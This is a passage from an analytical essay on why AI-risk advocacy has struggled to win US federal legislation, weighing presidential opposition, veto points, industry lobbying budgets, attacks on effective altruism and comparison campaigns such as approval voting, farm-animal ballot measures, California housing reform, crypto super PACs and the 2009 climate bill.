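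The president's position mattered much more. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that a typical group seeking change had a 24% chance of winning some change within two years if the administration did not oppose it, and a 6% chance if it did. AI-risk advocates' most important federal gain, the 2023 executive order, came from a president who wanted to act, and his successor revoked it.

### The many places to stop a bill

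A bill can fail with hardly any opponents, as happened on one of the 98 issues. In 1898 Congress taxed telephone calls as a luxury to help pay for the Spanish-American War. A century later nearly 100 groups, including phone companies and consumer organisations, wanted to abolish the tax, and nobody organised to defend it. The House voted to abolish it in May 2000, with only two members against. Senate leaders had other priorities and left the bill until the session was almost over. Supporters then attached it to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone, and the proposal died in committee.

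This happens so often because a bill has to survive every stage of the process, so opponents need to stop it at only one. Suppose a bill has a 70% chance of surviving each of five stages: the committee, a vote in one chamber, a vote in the other, negotiations over a common text, and the president's decision. Its overall chance is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. An opponent who halves the chance at any one stage, to 35%, cuts the total to about 8%. Real stages are not independent, since a popular bill is more likely to survive all of them, but opponents still have an advantage.

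These obstacles have also protected the advocates. In the fights over preemption, the industry needed Congress to act, while the advocates needed it to do nothing. Every attempt to override the state AI laws has failed so far, and there is no federal safety law either. A Congress biased towards inaction would produce both outcomes.

The state laws are also consistent with this explanation, because advocates won them in legislatures where a simple majority can pass a bill. But Democrats control the governments of California and New York, so the easier procedure was not the only difference from Congress.

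### What the companies spend

Technology companies have far more money for lobbying than AI-risk groups do. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) put the leading companies' total for 2025 at more than $100 million, the first time it had passed that mark.

| Organisation | Period | Reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2025 | $26.3 million |
| Amazon | 2025 | $17.9 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | 2025 | $13.1 million |
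| Microsoft | 2025 | $9.4 million |
| Nvidia | 2025 | $4.9 million |
| Center for AI Policy | Late 2023 to early 2025 | $0.5 million |

Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). At that rate, it spends as much in eight days as the Center for AI Policy reported in total while it was active. The advocates' disadvantage is unusually large, since the average business in the study of 98 issues spent only about six times as much on lobbying as the average citizen group.

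Spending by companies that specialise in AI is smaller but growing quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Issue One (2026), which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for six technology and AI companies in spring 2026, about three for every five members of Congress. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

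Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). It lobbied on export controls and AI safety standards, among other subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and it has often agreed with the advocates on both. The largest companies also lobby on taxes, privacy and content moderation, so only part of their spending concerns AI. In the 2026 elections, super PACs that wanted stricter AI rules outspent those that wanted lighter ones.

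The industry's advantage is clearest in everyday contact with Congress. A company with dozens of lobbyists can follow a bill through every committee and answer each aide's questions the same day, which the Center for AI Policy was far too small to do.

### The industry's arguments

The companies also have serious arguments that some legislators would accept without any lobbying. One is that delay harms people. If a new model could help to find a drug, a rule that delays the model for a year harms the patients who would have taken the drug that year, and they will never know it. Doescher (2026) gives the conservative version of this argument in her title, *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*. According to Forlini, the administration also worries that a slowdown would hurt the stock market, which shares in AI companies have pushed up.

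Another argument is that if American companies stop and Chinese ones continue, the world will get the same dangerous technology a little later, from a government that Americans trust less. This is a strong objection to a pause by the United States alone, which is why many supporters of a halt want a treaty. It has less force against requiring companies to publish safety plans, because writing one hardly slows a company down. The White House has not applied the argument consistently. It reversed a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, a decision that *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* listed among the policies that had benefited the companies spending heavily on lobbying.

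The third argument is that safety rules protect the companies already in the lead. Marc Andreessen, one of the main donors to Leading the Future, made this argument in a 2023 essay, using an old story about Prohibition. Sincere "Baptists" campaigned to ban alcohol, and "bootleggers" made money from the ban. Andreessen argued that the bootleggers in AI are executives who want regulation to keep out start-ups and free software. David Sacks has made a similar charge against Anthropic.

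Licensing could well have this effect, since a company with many lawyers can handle an application more easily than one with few. But the state laws that passed put most duties on the biggest companies, which gives start-ups a small advantage. Andreessen's theory also implies that the leading companies should welcome regulation. Anthropic did support California's law, but Meta helped lead the campaign against strict federal rules, and trade associations fought California's first bill.

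All three arguments are much stronger against licensing or a halt than against transparency, which helps explain why the advocates' wins have been on transparency. It also helps explain why a president who rejects the whole idea of catastrophic risk matters so much, since a less costly bill would not be enough to persuade him.

### How "effective altruist" became an insult

Bankman-Fried's fraud gave opponents an easy way to discredit the movement. They no longer had to explain why a philosophy that promotes charity was bad for the country, because they could point to a famous effective altruist who had stolen his customers' money and spent some of it on political donations.

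The federal government took up the attack in mid-September 2026, after Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and other industry leaders warned about the dangers of AI and several called for slower development. According to Scribner, President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the whole thing is a hoax". Sacks described groups linked to EA as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Forlini quoted the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accusing the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and one of his deputies calling its ideology "dangerous". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was running a campaign of internet memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, reported on an effort to make Amodei the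 public face of AI doom.

Shyam Sankar, an executive at the data company Palantir, made a longer version of the argument in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026). He called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and the right to impose it. He also objected that people who value everyone equally have no reason to put their own country or children first. Sankar is right that EA-linked donors paid for much of the field, but that doesn't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous, and many researchers who think it is have no connection to the movement.

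Critics on the left dislike EA for almost the opposite reason. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. She sees effective altruists as serving the technology billionaires, while Sankar sees them as trying to keep the technology from the public. These accusations conflict, but together they leave the movement with few defenders. A Republican who works with an EA-funded group can expect criticism from the White House, and a progressive who does so can expect it from anti-monopoly activists.

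### Whether voters know the term

Very few Americans know what effective altruism (EA) is. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in the movement, surveyed about 5,600 adults in early 2025. Twelve per cent said they had heard of EA, but after checking their answers the researchers estimated that only 1–2% really had. The FTX scandal seems to have made little difference to public awareness. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* compared polls from May 2022, before FTX collapsed, with others up to October 2023 and found no dramatic rise.

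More of the people who knew about effective altruism viewed it positively than negatively. In *Pulse 2024*, a survey of 4,890 adults, 51% of those who passed the strictest test of knowledge about the movement viewed it positively and 38% negatively. If about one person in a hundred passed that test, these figures come from only several dozen people. Among those who had never heard of effective altruism, 64% liked its main ideas when the researchers described them, and 9% did not.

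All these polls came before the attacks of September 2026, which must have made the name better known. Still, the polls make it unlikely that the label lost the movement many votes in earlier elections. The damage was probably greater among the few thousand people who write about politics, work in Congress or give large donations, because they had read about Bankman-Fried and could recognise the groups his movement funded.

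The attacks of 2026 may not have persuaded the public either. Forlini noted that hostility to AI seemed to grow after they began, and cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But the attacks could still sway Republican legislators, who have more reason to fear the president than public opinion. Hallas (2026) suggested in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that Trump's position was setting him up for a fight with Congress and industry leaders.

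### A left-leaning movement under a Republican president

The movement's politics made it easier to attack. Most effective altruists lean left, and the movement's closest contacts in the White House had worked for President Biden. Any group so closely tied to one administration would have lost access under the next.

The movement kept more access in Congress, where the Horizon Institute had placed more fellows with Republicans than with Democrats. While Senator Jim Banks of Indiana was hosting one of the fellows, his office worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a leading progressive, on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China, according to the Washington Examiner. Limits on chip sales appeal to conservatives on national security grounds, so Banks could support them without being persuaded that AI might escape human control.

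Some effective altruists had anticipated this problem. *Go Republican, Young EA!*, published under a pseudonym in 2022, argued that members who wanted to work in partisan politics should almost all join the Republican Party. Republicans had an even chance of winning the presidency in 2024 and already controlled both the legislature and the governorship in 23 states. Few young graduates wanted to work for them, so a capable newcomer would rise faster. For example, about 70% of lawyers who gave to political campaigns leaned Democratic, but Republican presidents would probably appoint about half of future federal judges. The paper also argued that a newcomer would make more difference in the party that cared less about the movement's causes, because in the other party they would only replace somebody similar.

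Readers raised several objections:

- A party expects its members to share its beliefs. Republicans might treat a left-leaning recruit who cared only about AI as a "hostile invader".
- A recruit might not replace a worse Republican. He or she might just make the party larger, and would have to help elect its other candidates.
- New candidates usually raise their first money from friends and family. A recruit from a liberal background might get none, and building a new network could take longer than the arrival of advanced AI.

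The author conceded exceptions for academics and for people working on city politics or animal welfare. One reader who had lobbied Republicans on immigration found that they would listen to proposals for cutting red tape, even while their party made the border a campaign issue. Another suggested the more modest aim of making conservatives already in the movement feel welcome and encouraging them to enter politics. This avoids the problem of sincerity, but the movement has few conservatives.

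Few seem to have followed the advice, and the movement mostly tried to reach Republicans by spending on lobbying and campaigns. This spending gained little that lasted, since Bankman-Fried's lobbying group soon lost its funding and most of the Republicans Public First backed in competitive races lost. The best results came from Republicans who had their own reasons to act, such as Banks, who was concerned about China, and Jay Obernolte, who wanted one national standard. This doesn't show that recruitment would have failed, since hardly anyone tried it for long enough.

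### Newcomers who did better

The main objection to blaming outside forces alone is that other newcomers faced the same Congress and either got more from it or bypassed it. The crypto industry also had a reputation for fraud after FTX, but it won a federal law in 2025. Housing reformers and opponents of data centres won in states and towns.

Defenders of the explanation can reply that the advocates' task was harder. The crypto industry had the president on its side. Most opponents of data centres could win in a single town, and they asked for something their neighbours would notice. AI-risk advocates want to impose costs on powerful companies to prevent a disaster that has not happened, and if they succeed, nobody will see what they prevented. They have also had little time. In 62 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, lobbying began before the initial two-year study period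 and continued after it. Because more of these issues had changed after four years than after two, the Progressive Policy Institute suggested that groups that are patient and build alliances can be ready when an opportunity comes.

That reply explains the missing federal law well, but it explains less of the movement's other failures. The Senate's rules don't explain why Carrick Flynn was a stranger to Oregon's voters or why the Center for AI Policy depended on a few grantmakers. The movement also helped create some of the outside forces that hurt it. Bankman-Fried was a donor to the movement, and its leaders had promoted him. Its shortage of conservatives reflects where it recruited and what its largest funder would pay for. The White House might have opposed AI regulation anyway, but a movement with more Republican allies would have been harder to portray as a left-wing plot.

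The next few years will test this explanation better than the last few have. In January 2027 the advocates will have a friendlier Congress but the same hostile president, so another two years without a federal law would not be surprising. If they still have no such law after several years under a president who wants one, it will be much harder to blame the opposition.

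## Comparisons that separate the explanations

A friendlier president would test how much the opposition matters, but the next presidential term does not begin until January 2029. Other campaigns can provide some evidence sooner. Campaigns for voting reform, farm-animal welfare and housing shared some of EA's donors or members with AI-risk advocacy, but had different opponents and demands. The crypto industry and the climate movement had different people and much more money, but they also needed votes from Congress.

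### What each explanation predicts

All five explanations fit the fact that Congress has passed no law on catastrophic AI risk, but they predict different outcomes for other campaigns.

| Main obstacle | Which campaigns should win | What should make a win last |
|---|---|---|
| People | Those run by experienced political operatives | Staff who stay and know the legislators |
| Money | Those with larger budgets | Many donors rather than one |
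| Local roots | Those whose supporters live where the decision is made | Members who would punish a legislator for reversing it |
| Strategy | Those with a clear, achievable demand and well-chosen allies | Allies who benefit from the change |
| Opposition | Those with weak opponents, or few stages at which to lose | No higher authority willing to overturn it |

The most useful cases are those where two explanations predict opposite results. A rich campaign with few local supporters should usually win if lack of money is the main obstacle, but usually lose if lack of local roots is. Skilled lobbyists facing a hostile party should do well if the movement's problem is a lack of skilled people, but badly if its problem is its opponents. If strategy matters most, activists facing similar voters should win with a modest proposal and lose with a sweeping one. A reform popular in one city should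 survive if local support is enough, but not if the state government can cancel it.

### Approval voting in Fargo and St. Louis

Under approval voting, people can vote for as many candidates as they like, and the candidates with the most votes win. Supporters hope it will stop similar candidates from splitting the vote. The Center for Election Science, a nonprofit that promotes the method and received grants from Open Philanthropy, helped campaigns for it in Fargo, North Dakota, and St. Louis, Missouri.

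Fargo's elections had an obvious problem. Candidates had won city commission seats with very small shares of the vote in crowded races, according to the Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo’s unusual voting system* (2025). In 2018, more than 30,000 residents voted to adopt approval voting, according to the local campaign, Reform Fargo.

Fargo used approval voting in three elections. *Fargo’s odd voting system banned by North Dakota Legislature* (Gall, 2025) reports that winners' support rose from about 17% in 2018 to about 45% in 2024. This comparison overstates the reform's benefit, because shares rise automatically when each voter can choose several candidates. But the mayor supported the system, and a city commissioner defended it before the legislature.

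State legislators wanted to end approval voting anyway. The governor vetoed a ban in 2023 (Center of the American Experiment, *North Dakota set to ban ranked-choice and approval voting*). In 2025 the state Senate passed another by 38 votes to 8 (AM 1100 The Flag, *North Dakota Senate votes to prohibit ranked-choice, approval voting*). A new governor, Kelly Armstrong, signed it on 16 April, telling KFGO (2025) that the state needed a consistent and efficient voting method.

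St. Louis adopted approval voting in November 2020 with about 68% of the vote, and used it to choose the finalists for mayor in 2021 and 2025. Missouri also restricted unusual voting methods through a 2024 constitutional amendment aimed mainly at ranked-choice voting, but the amendment included an exception that covered St. Louis.

The two cities had the same reform, the same national supporter and a similar campaign, so people, money and strategy do little to explain why only one city lost the reform. The difference came from the state governments. This supports the explanation from opposition, though perhaps less strongly than it seems, because Republicans controlled both states and those in Missouri could have left out the exception. With only two cities, luck could account for the whole difference.

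Local roots explain the original victories better than they explain which victories lasted. Fargo's residents and mayor could win a city election, but they had few allies elsewhere in the state, and a change of governor was enough to defeat them. AI-risk advocates are in a similar position with the federal government, since their most important laws are state laws that Congress could override.

### Farm-animal ballot measures

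In November 2018 almost 63% of California voters approved Proposition 12. It set minimum space requirements for egg-laying hens, breeding pigs and veal calves, and banned the sale of eggs and meat from animals kept in less space, even in another state. The Humane Society of the United States led the campaign, and Open Philanthropy's political arm was a major donor. Pork producers sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023.

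Activists asked for much more in 2024. In Sonoma County, California, a coalition led by Direct Action Everywhere proposed to ban large factory farms, which would have closed 21 of them. In Denver, a new organisation called Pro-Animal Future proposed to ban slaughterhouses. The city had only one, but it was the country's largest lamb slaughterhouse, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Lessons from a New Wave of Pro-Animal Ballot Initiatives*.

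Both measures failed badly in places that voted heavily for Kamala Harris on the same day. In Denver, 64.6% of voters rejected the ban, according to The National Provisioner's *Denver voters reject ordinance banning slaughterhouses* (2024). In Sonoma, the count a week after the election was nearly 158,000 against and 27,200 in favour (McLaughlin, *California county rejects ballot measure to outlaw large cattle poultry farms*, 2024), or about 15% support.

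The most natural explanation is strategic. Proposition 12 let farmers stay in business if they gave animals more room, while the 2024 measures would have shut down particular businesses. National polls had found that nearly half of Americans supported banning factory farms and slaughterhouses, but far fewer people voted that way when they could name the business that would close. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence have similar polls and should expect to lose some of that support in a real campaign.

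But the modest campaign also had better operatives and weaker local opponents. The Humane Society had run ballot campaigns for decades, whereas Pro-Animal Future was new. Most of the pork producers affected by Proposition 12 were in other states and could not vote in California. In 2024 the opponents were local. Sonoma's Farm Bureau celebrated the result at a watch party in Santa Rosa, according to KQED's *Sonoma County Voters Reject Measure J in Support of Local Farming* (2024). Denver's slaughterhouse employed people in one of the city's poorest neighbourhoods. The spokesman for the Denver opposition accused "activists from New Orleans and California" of using out-of-state money against a local company, according to Bovine Veterinarian's *Denver Voters Reject Slaughterhouse Ban* (2024). Carrick Flynn's rivals had made much the same charge in Oregon.

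The activists in Sonoma also faced well-funded opponents, who raised almost $2 million, Sentient Media reported. An organiser of the measure blamed the opponents' false claims and public confusion over what counted as a factory farm. Both probably reduced support, but the measure won only 15% of the vote, so a clearer definition alone would not have come close to passing it.

A third measure from 2024 helps to separate some of these causes. Voters in Berkeley, California, passed a ban on factory farms, but the city had none, so no local business would close. The result weakens the idea that a sweeping demand always loses, and suggests that local opponents were a major reason for the defeats in Denver and Sonoma. However, Berkeley is one of the most left-wing cities in the country, so it might have passed the ban even if it had factory farms.

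### Housing reform

Like an AI-risk group, California YIMBY, which lobbies the state government to allow more housing, got most of its recorded grant money from a single source. Open Philanthropy's political arm gave it $5.8 million (59%) of the $9.9 million in grants listed in tax filings for 2020–24, according to Grantable's *California YIMBY*. The filings leave out gifts from individuals.

When Open Philanthropy recommended an early grant to the new organisation, it called the grant "unusually risky" and expected the organisation to have trouble recruiting the right team and growing. But it kept funding the organisation, with $2.6 million over two years from 2021 and then another $3 million over two years, according to its grant records.

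That patience mattered because the group's most ambitious proposal took seven years to pass. In 2018 Scott Wiener introduced a bill to allow apartment buildings near public transport across California, and it died in its first committee. A revised version fell three votes short in the state Senate in January 2020. Meanwhile the legislature passed smaller housing laws, including the 2023 extension of the 2017 law on faster approvals. Wiener brought the public transport proposal back in 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it that October, less than two weeks after signing Wiener's AI safety law.

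Of these cases, housing reform is the strongest evidence against the idea that EA-linked money ruins a political project, or that a group cannot last while it depends on one large donor. The Center for AI Policy closed after two years, partly because its funders lost interest. Open Philanthropy kept funding California YIMBY after the defeats of 2018 and 2020, and the group might have closed otherwise. So an organisation can last with a single large donor if that donor keeps funding it.

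Local roots may explain why housing reformers had a movement worth supporting. They could recruit renters in almost any California city because renters wanted lower rents. These renters could speak at council meetings and were visible to their legislators. AI safety laws offer voters no such direct benefit. Builders and many employers also wanted more housing, so the reformers had allies with money and lobbyists.

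The housing record also supports the explanations based on people and strategy, but it doesn't show which factor mattered most. Wiener knew the legislature well, California YIMBY hired professional lobbyists, and both accepted compromises to pass smaller laws while the larger bill failed. Rising rents might have led legislators to act even without an organised campaign. Open Philanthropy also funded housing groups in other expensive areas, including Seattle and Washington, DC. Comparing all of them would be a fairer test than studying California alone, because the California campaign is already known to have succeeded.

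### The crypto industry's super PAC

The super PAC Fairshake is the best test of what money can do, because few political newcomers have had so much. Its main backers were the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune's *Coinbase donates 25 million to super PAC Fairshake* (2024) reported that it spent more than $10 million in early 2024 against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost her primary for the Senate in California. That autumn Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator critical of crypto, who also lost. Coinbase's chief executive boasted afterwards that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

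Crypto's reputation for winning elections came partly from backing likely winners and joining races where another group spent heavily. White found that forecasters had given at least a three-in-four chance of winning to 82% of the candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase. According to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, Fairshake and its affiliates also spent in four of the six House races where the super PAC of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, spent the most. AIPAC's group spent $9.87 million against Jamaal Bowman of New York, and Fairshake added $2.08 million a month later.

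Still, the fear helped the crypto industry. In July 2025 President Trump signed a law setting rules for stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value in dollars. It had passed the Senate by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122, with many Democrats in favour. *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) credited its passage to the dozens of crypto-friendly members whom the industry had helped elect. But the industry had other advantages. The president supported the bill, and no large group of voters was demanding its defeat. The industry also had something like a membership in Stand With Crypto, whose almost one million members had sent Congress more than 200,000 emails and calls by mid-2024.

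The industry's larger bill, the Clarity Act, would have created rules for the rest of the crypto market. On 15 September 2026, it got 49 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate, and every Democrat and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Fairshake had not yet suffered its November defeats, and its allies still had a large reserve, but the threat of that spending did not win over any Democrats.

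Crypto groups did worse in the general election. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that they spent more than $40 million supporting Jon Husted in Ohio and another $24 million opposing Brown, who was running for the state's other Senate seat. Brown won, and Fairshake lost three of the four competitive general-election races it entered. White calculated that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent in the cycle had backed losing candidates.

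The crypto industry's money did better in primaries, where no national swing could outweigh it. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and run-offs, and $30.8 million of that (64%) supported winners, though some of those candidates would have won anyway.

Fairshake had an enormous budget and experienced political operatives, so its losses weaken the explanations based on money and people. The losses fit the explanation based on opposition better, since results moved with the balance between the parties. Fairshake's strategy also contributed. It presented itself as bipartisan, but its network spent about $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats, and $36 million opposing Democrats. In Alabama, crypto groups helped elect the Democrat Shomari Figures in 2024, then paid to oppose him in 2026. He won again and now has little reason to help them.

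The crypto industry did get something for its money. The stablecoin law is still in force, and by that measure the industry has achieved more in Congress than AI-risk advocates have. Its record suggests that a large super PAC can speed up a bill that the president and many members already accept, but cannot force through one that a united party opposes.

### The climate bill of 2009–10

The campaign for a federal cap on carbon emissions is the one most like AI-risk advocacy. Scientists and professional advocates led it, and they asked powerful companies to accept immediate costs to prevent a future disaster. Under "cap and trade", the government would limit total emissions and issue permits that companies could buy and sell. Congress had adopted a similar system for acid rain in 1990, with the support of a Republican president, and it had reduced acid rain cheaply.

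Theda Skocpol, whose work on membership federations is also relevant to AI-risk groups, studied why the 2009 climate bill failed. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013) describes how five large environmental groups and more than two dozen chief executives formed the US Climate Action Partnership and worked out a detailed plan in private. Each member paid $100,000 a year. The environmentalists expected the companies to bring Republican votes. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, but it needed 60 votes in the Senate, and no Republican senator would support it. The Democratic leader gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote.

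The climate campaign had enough money, experienced lobbyists and a specific bill for them to promote, so on those grounds it should have done well. Foundations had committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to work on climate change, though much of it was for other countries and other projects. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection alone spent about $80–100 million a year.

Skocpol compares it with the campaign for President Obama's health reform, which Congress passed in March 2010. A coalition called Health Care for America Now had $47 million over about two years, roughly half of what Gore's group spent in one year. It used the money to connect unions, consumer groups and community organisations in dozens of states, starting in 2008, and to keep pressing Democratic members of Congress in their districts. When the Democrats lost a crucial Senate seat in January 2010, these groups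 dropped their favourite proposal, a public insurance plan, and urged Congress to pass what remained.

The climate campaign had no comparable network. Its insiders negotiated the details while its advertising promised jobs and cleaner air in general terms. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents told families it would cost them up to $3,100 a year. Skocpol also found that the bargain with business was lopsided. A company could help write the bill and also belong to a trade association that fought it, while the environmental groups had committed everything to a deal and kept making concessions to save it. AI-risk groups that rely on an AI company's support should expect a similar imbalance, because the company will have other ways to protect its interests.

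This is good evidence that money and expertise were not enough, but weaker evidence that a local network would have saved the climate bill. Health reform was the president's higher priority and offered millions of people insurance. Congress could also finish it with a procedure that required only a simple majority in the Senate. Skocpol acknowledged in *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted in April 2009 to rule out that procedure for climate legislation. Senate staff and other insiders she interviewed dismissed the health coalition's contribution, so her claim that it was pivotal depends on her own reading of events.

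Skocpol argued that the climate bill failed because it had a bad plan, while some of its supporters thought it had come close and needed only better luck or tactics. She said that next time reformers would need unions, churches and community groups, along with a benefit that families could see, such as a yearly cheque from a carbon tax. The journalist David Roberts used her evidence to argue, in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, that the root of the failure was instead the radicalisation of the conservative movement, which few people in Washington had expected.

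The history supports Roberts's view of the Senate. Private bargaining had worked in 1990, but by 2010 Republicans who had sponsored climate bills feared losing their primaries. The health coalition did not overcome that obstacle either, since its bill passed without a single Republican vote. AI-risk advocates need support from both parties for most federal laws, so a network that can unite only Democrats would help them more in New York and California than in the Senate.

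### The cases side by side

| Case | Result | What lasted | Supports | Weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Won in Fargo (2018) and St. Louis (2020) | Banned in Fargo in 2025; St. Louis used it again that year | Opposition | The idea that local roots are enough |
| Farm-animal measures | Proposition 12 won (2018); Denver and Sonoma bans lost (2024) | Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12 in 2023 | Strategy and local roots | The idea that favourable polls are enough |
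| Housing reform | Several California laws, 2017–25 | The laws and the main group | Local roots, people and strategy | The idea that dependence on one donor must end a group |
| Fairshake | Stablecoin law (2025); lost the Clarity Act vote and three of four competitive general-election races (2026) | The stablecoin law | Opposition | Money and people |
| Cap and trade | Passed the House 219–212 (2009); no Senate vote | No federal law | Opposition and local roots | Money and people |

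A lack of money is the least convincing complete explanation. Fairshake and the climate campaign had far more money than AI-risk advocates had before 2026, and both lost their most important fights in the Senate. Money still matters, since California YIMBY needed a patient donor for years. There is a similar but weaker case against blaming a shortage of skilled people, because skilled operatives may have got Fairshake's first law passed and helped housing reformers choose their compromises.

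Five cases are too few for a precise ranking, and they differ in more than the features being tested. Voters decided some of them directly, whereas the federal campaigns had to get through the Senate. Researchers also tend to notice a campaign's "local roots" after it wins and call its demand "unrealistic" after it loses. A fairer comparison would judge each campaign's supporters and proposal before the result was known, as *Lobbying and Policy Change* did in choosing issues without regard to their outcomes.

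The local-roots and opposition explanations are the hardest to separate, because strong opponents often have local roots too. Sonoma's farmers belonged to an established county organisation. About 900 local Tea Party groups met regularly during Obama's first term, and they gave Republican senators a reason to abandon the climate bill that lobbying could not match. The climate campaign might have lost because it lacked such groups or because its opponents had them, and a single defeat is not enough to tell which mattered more.
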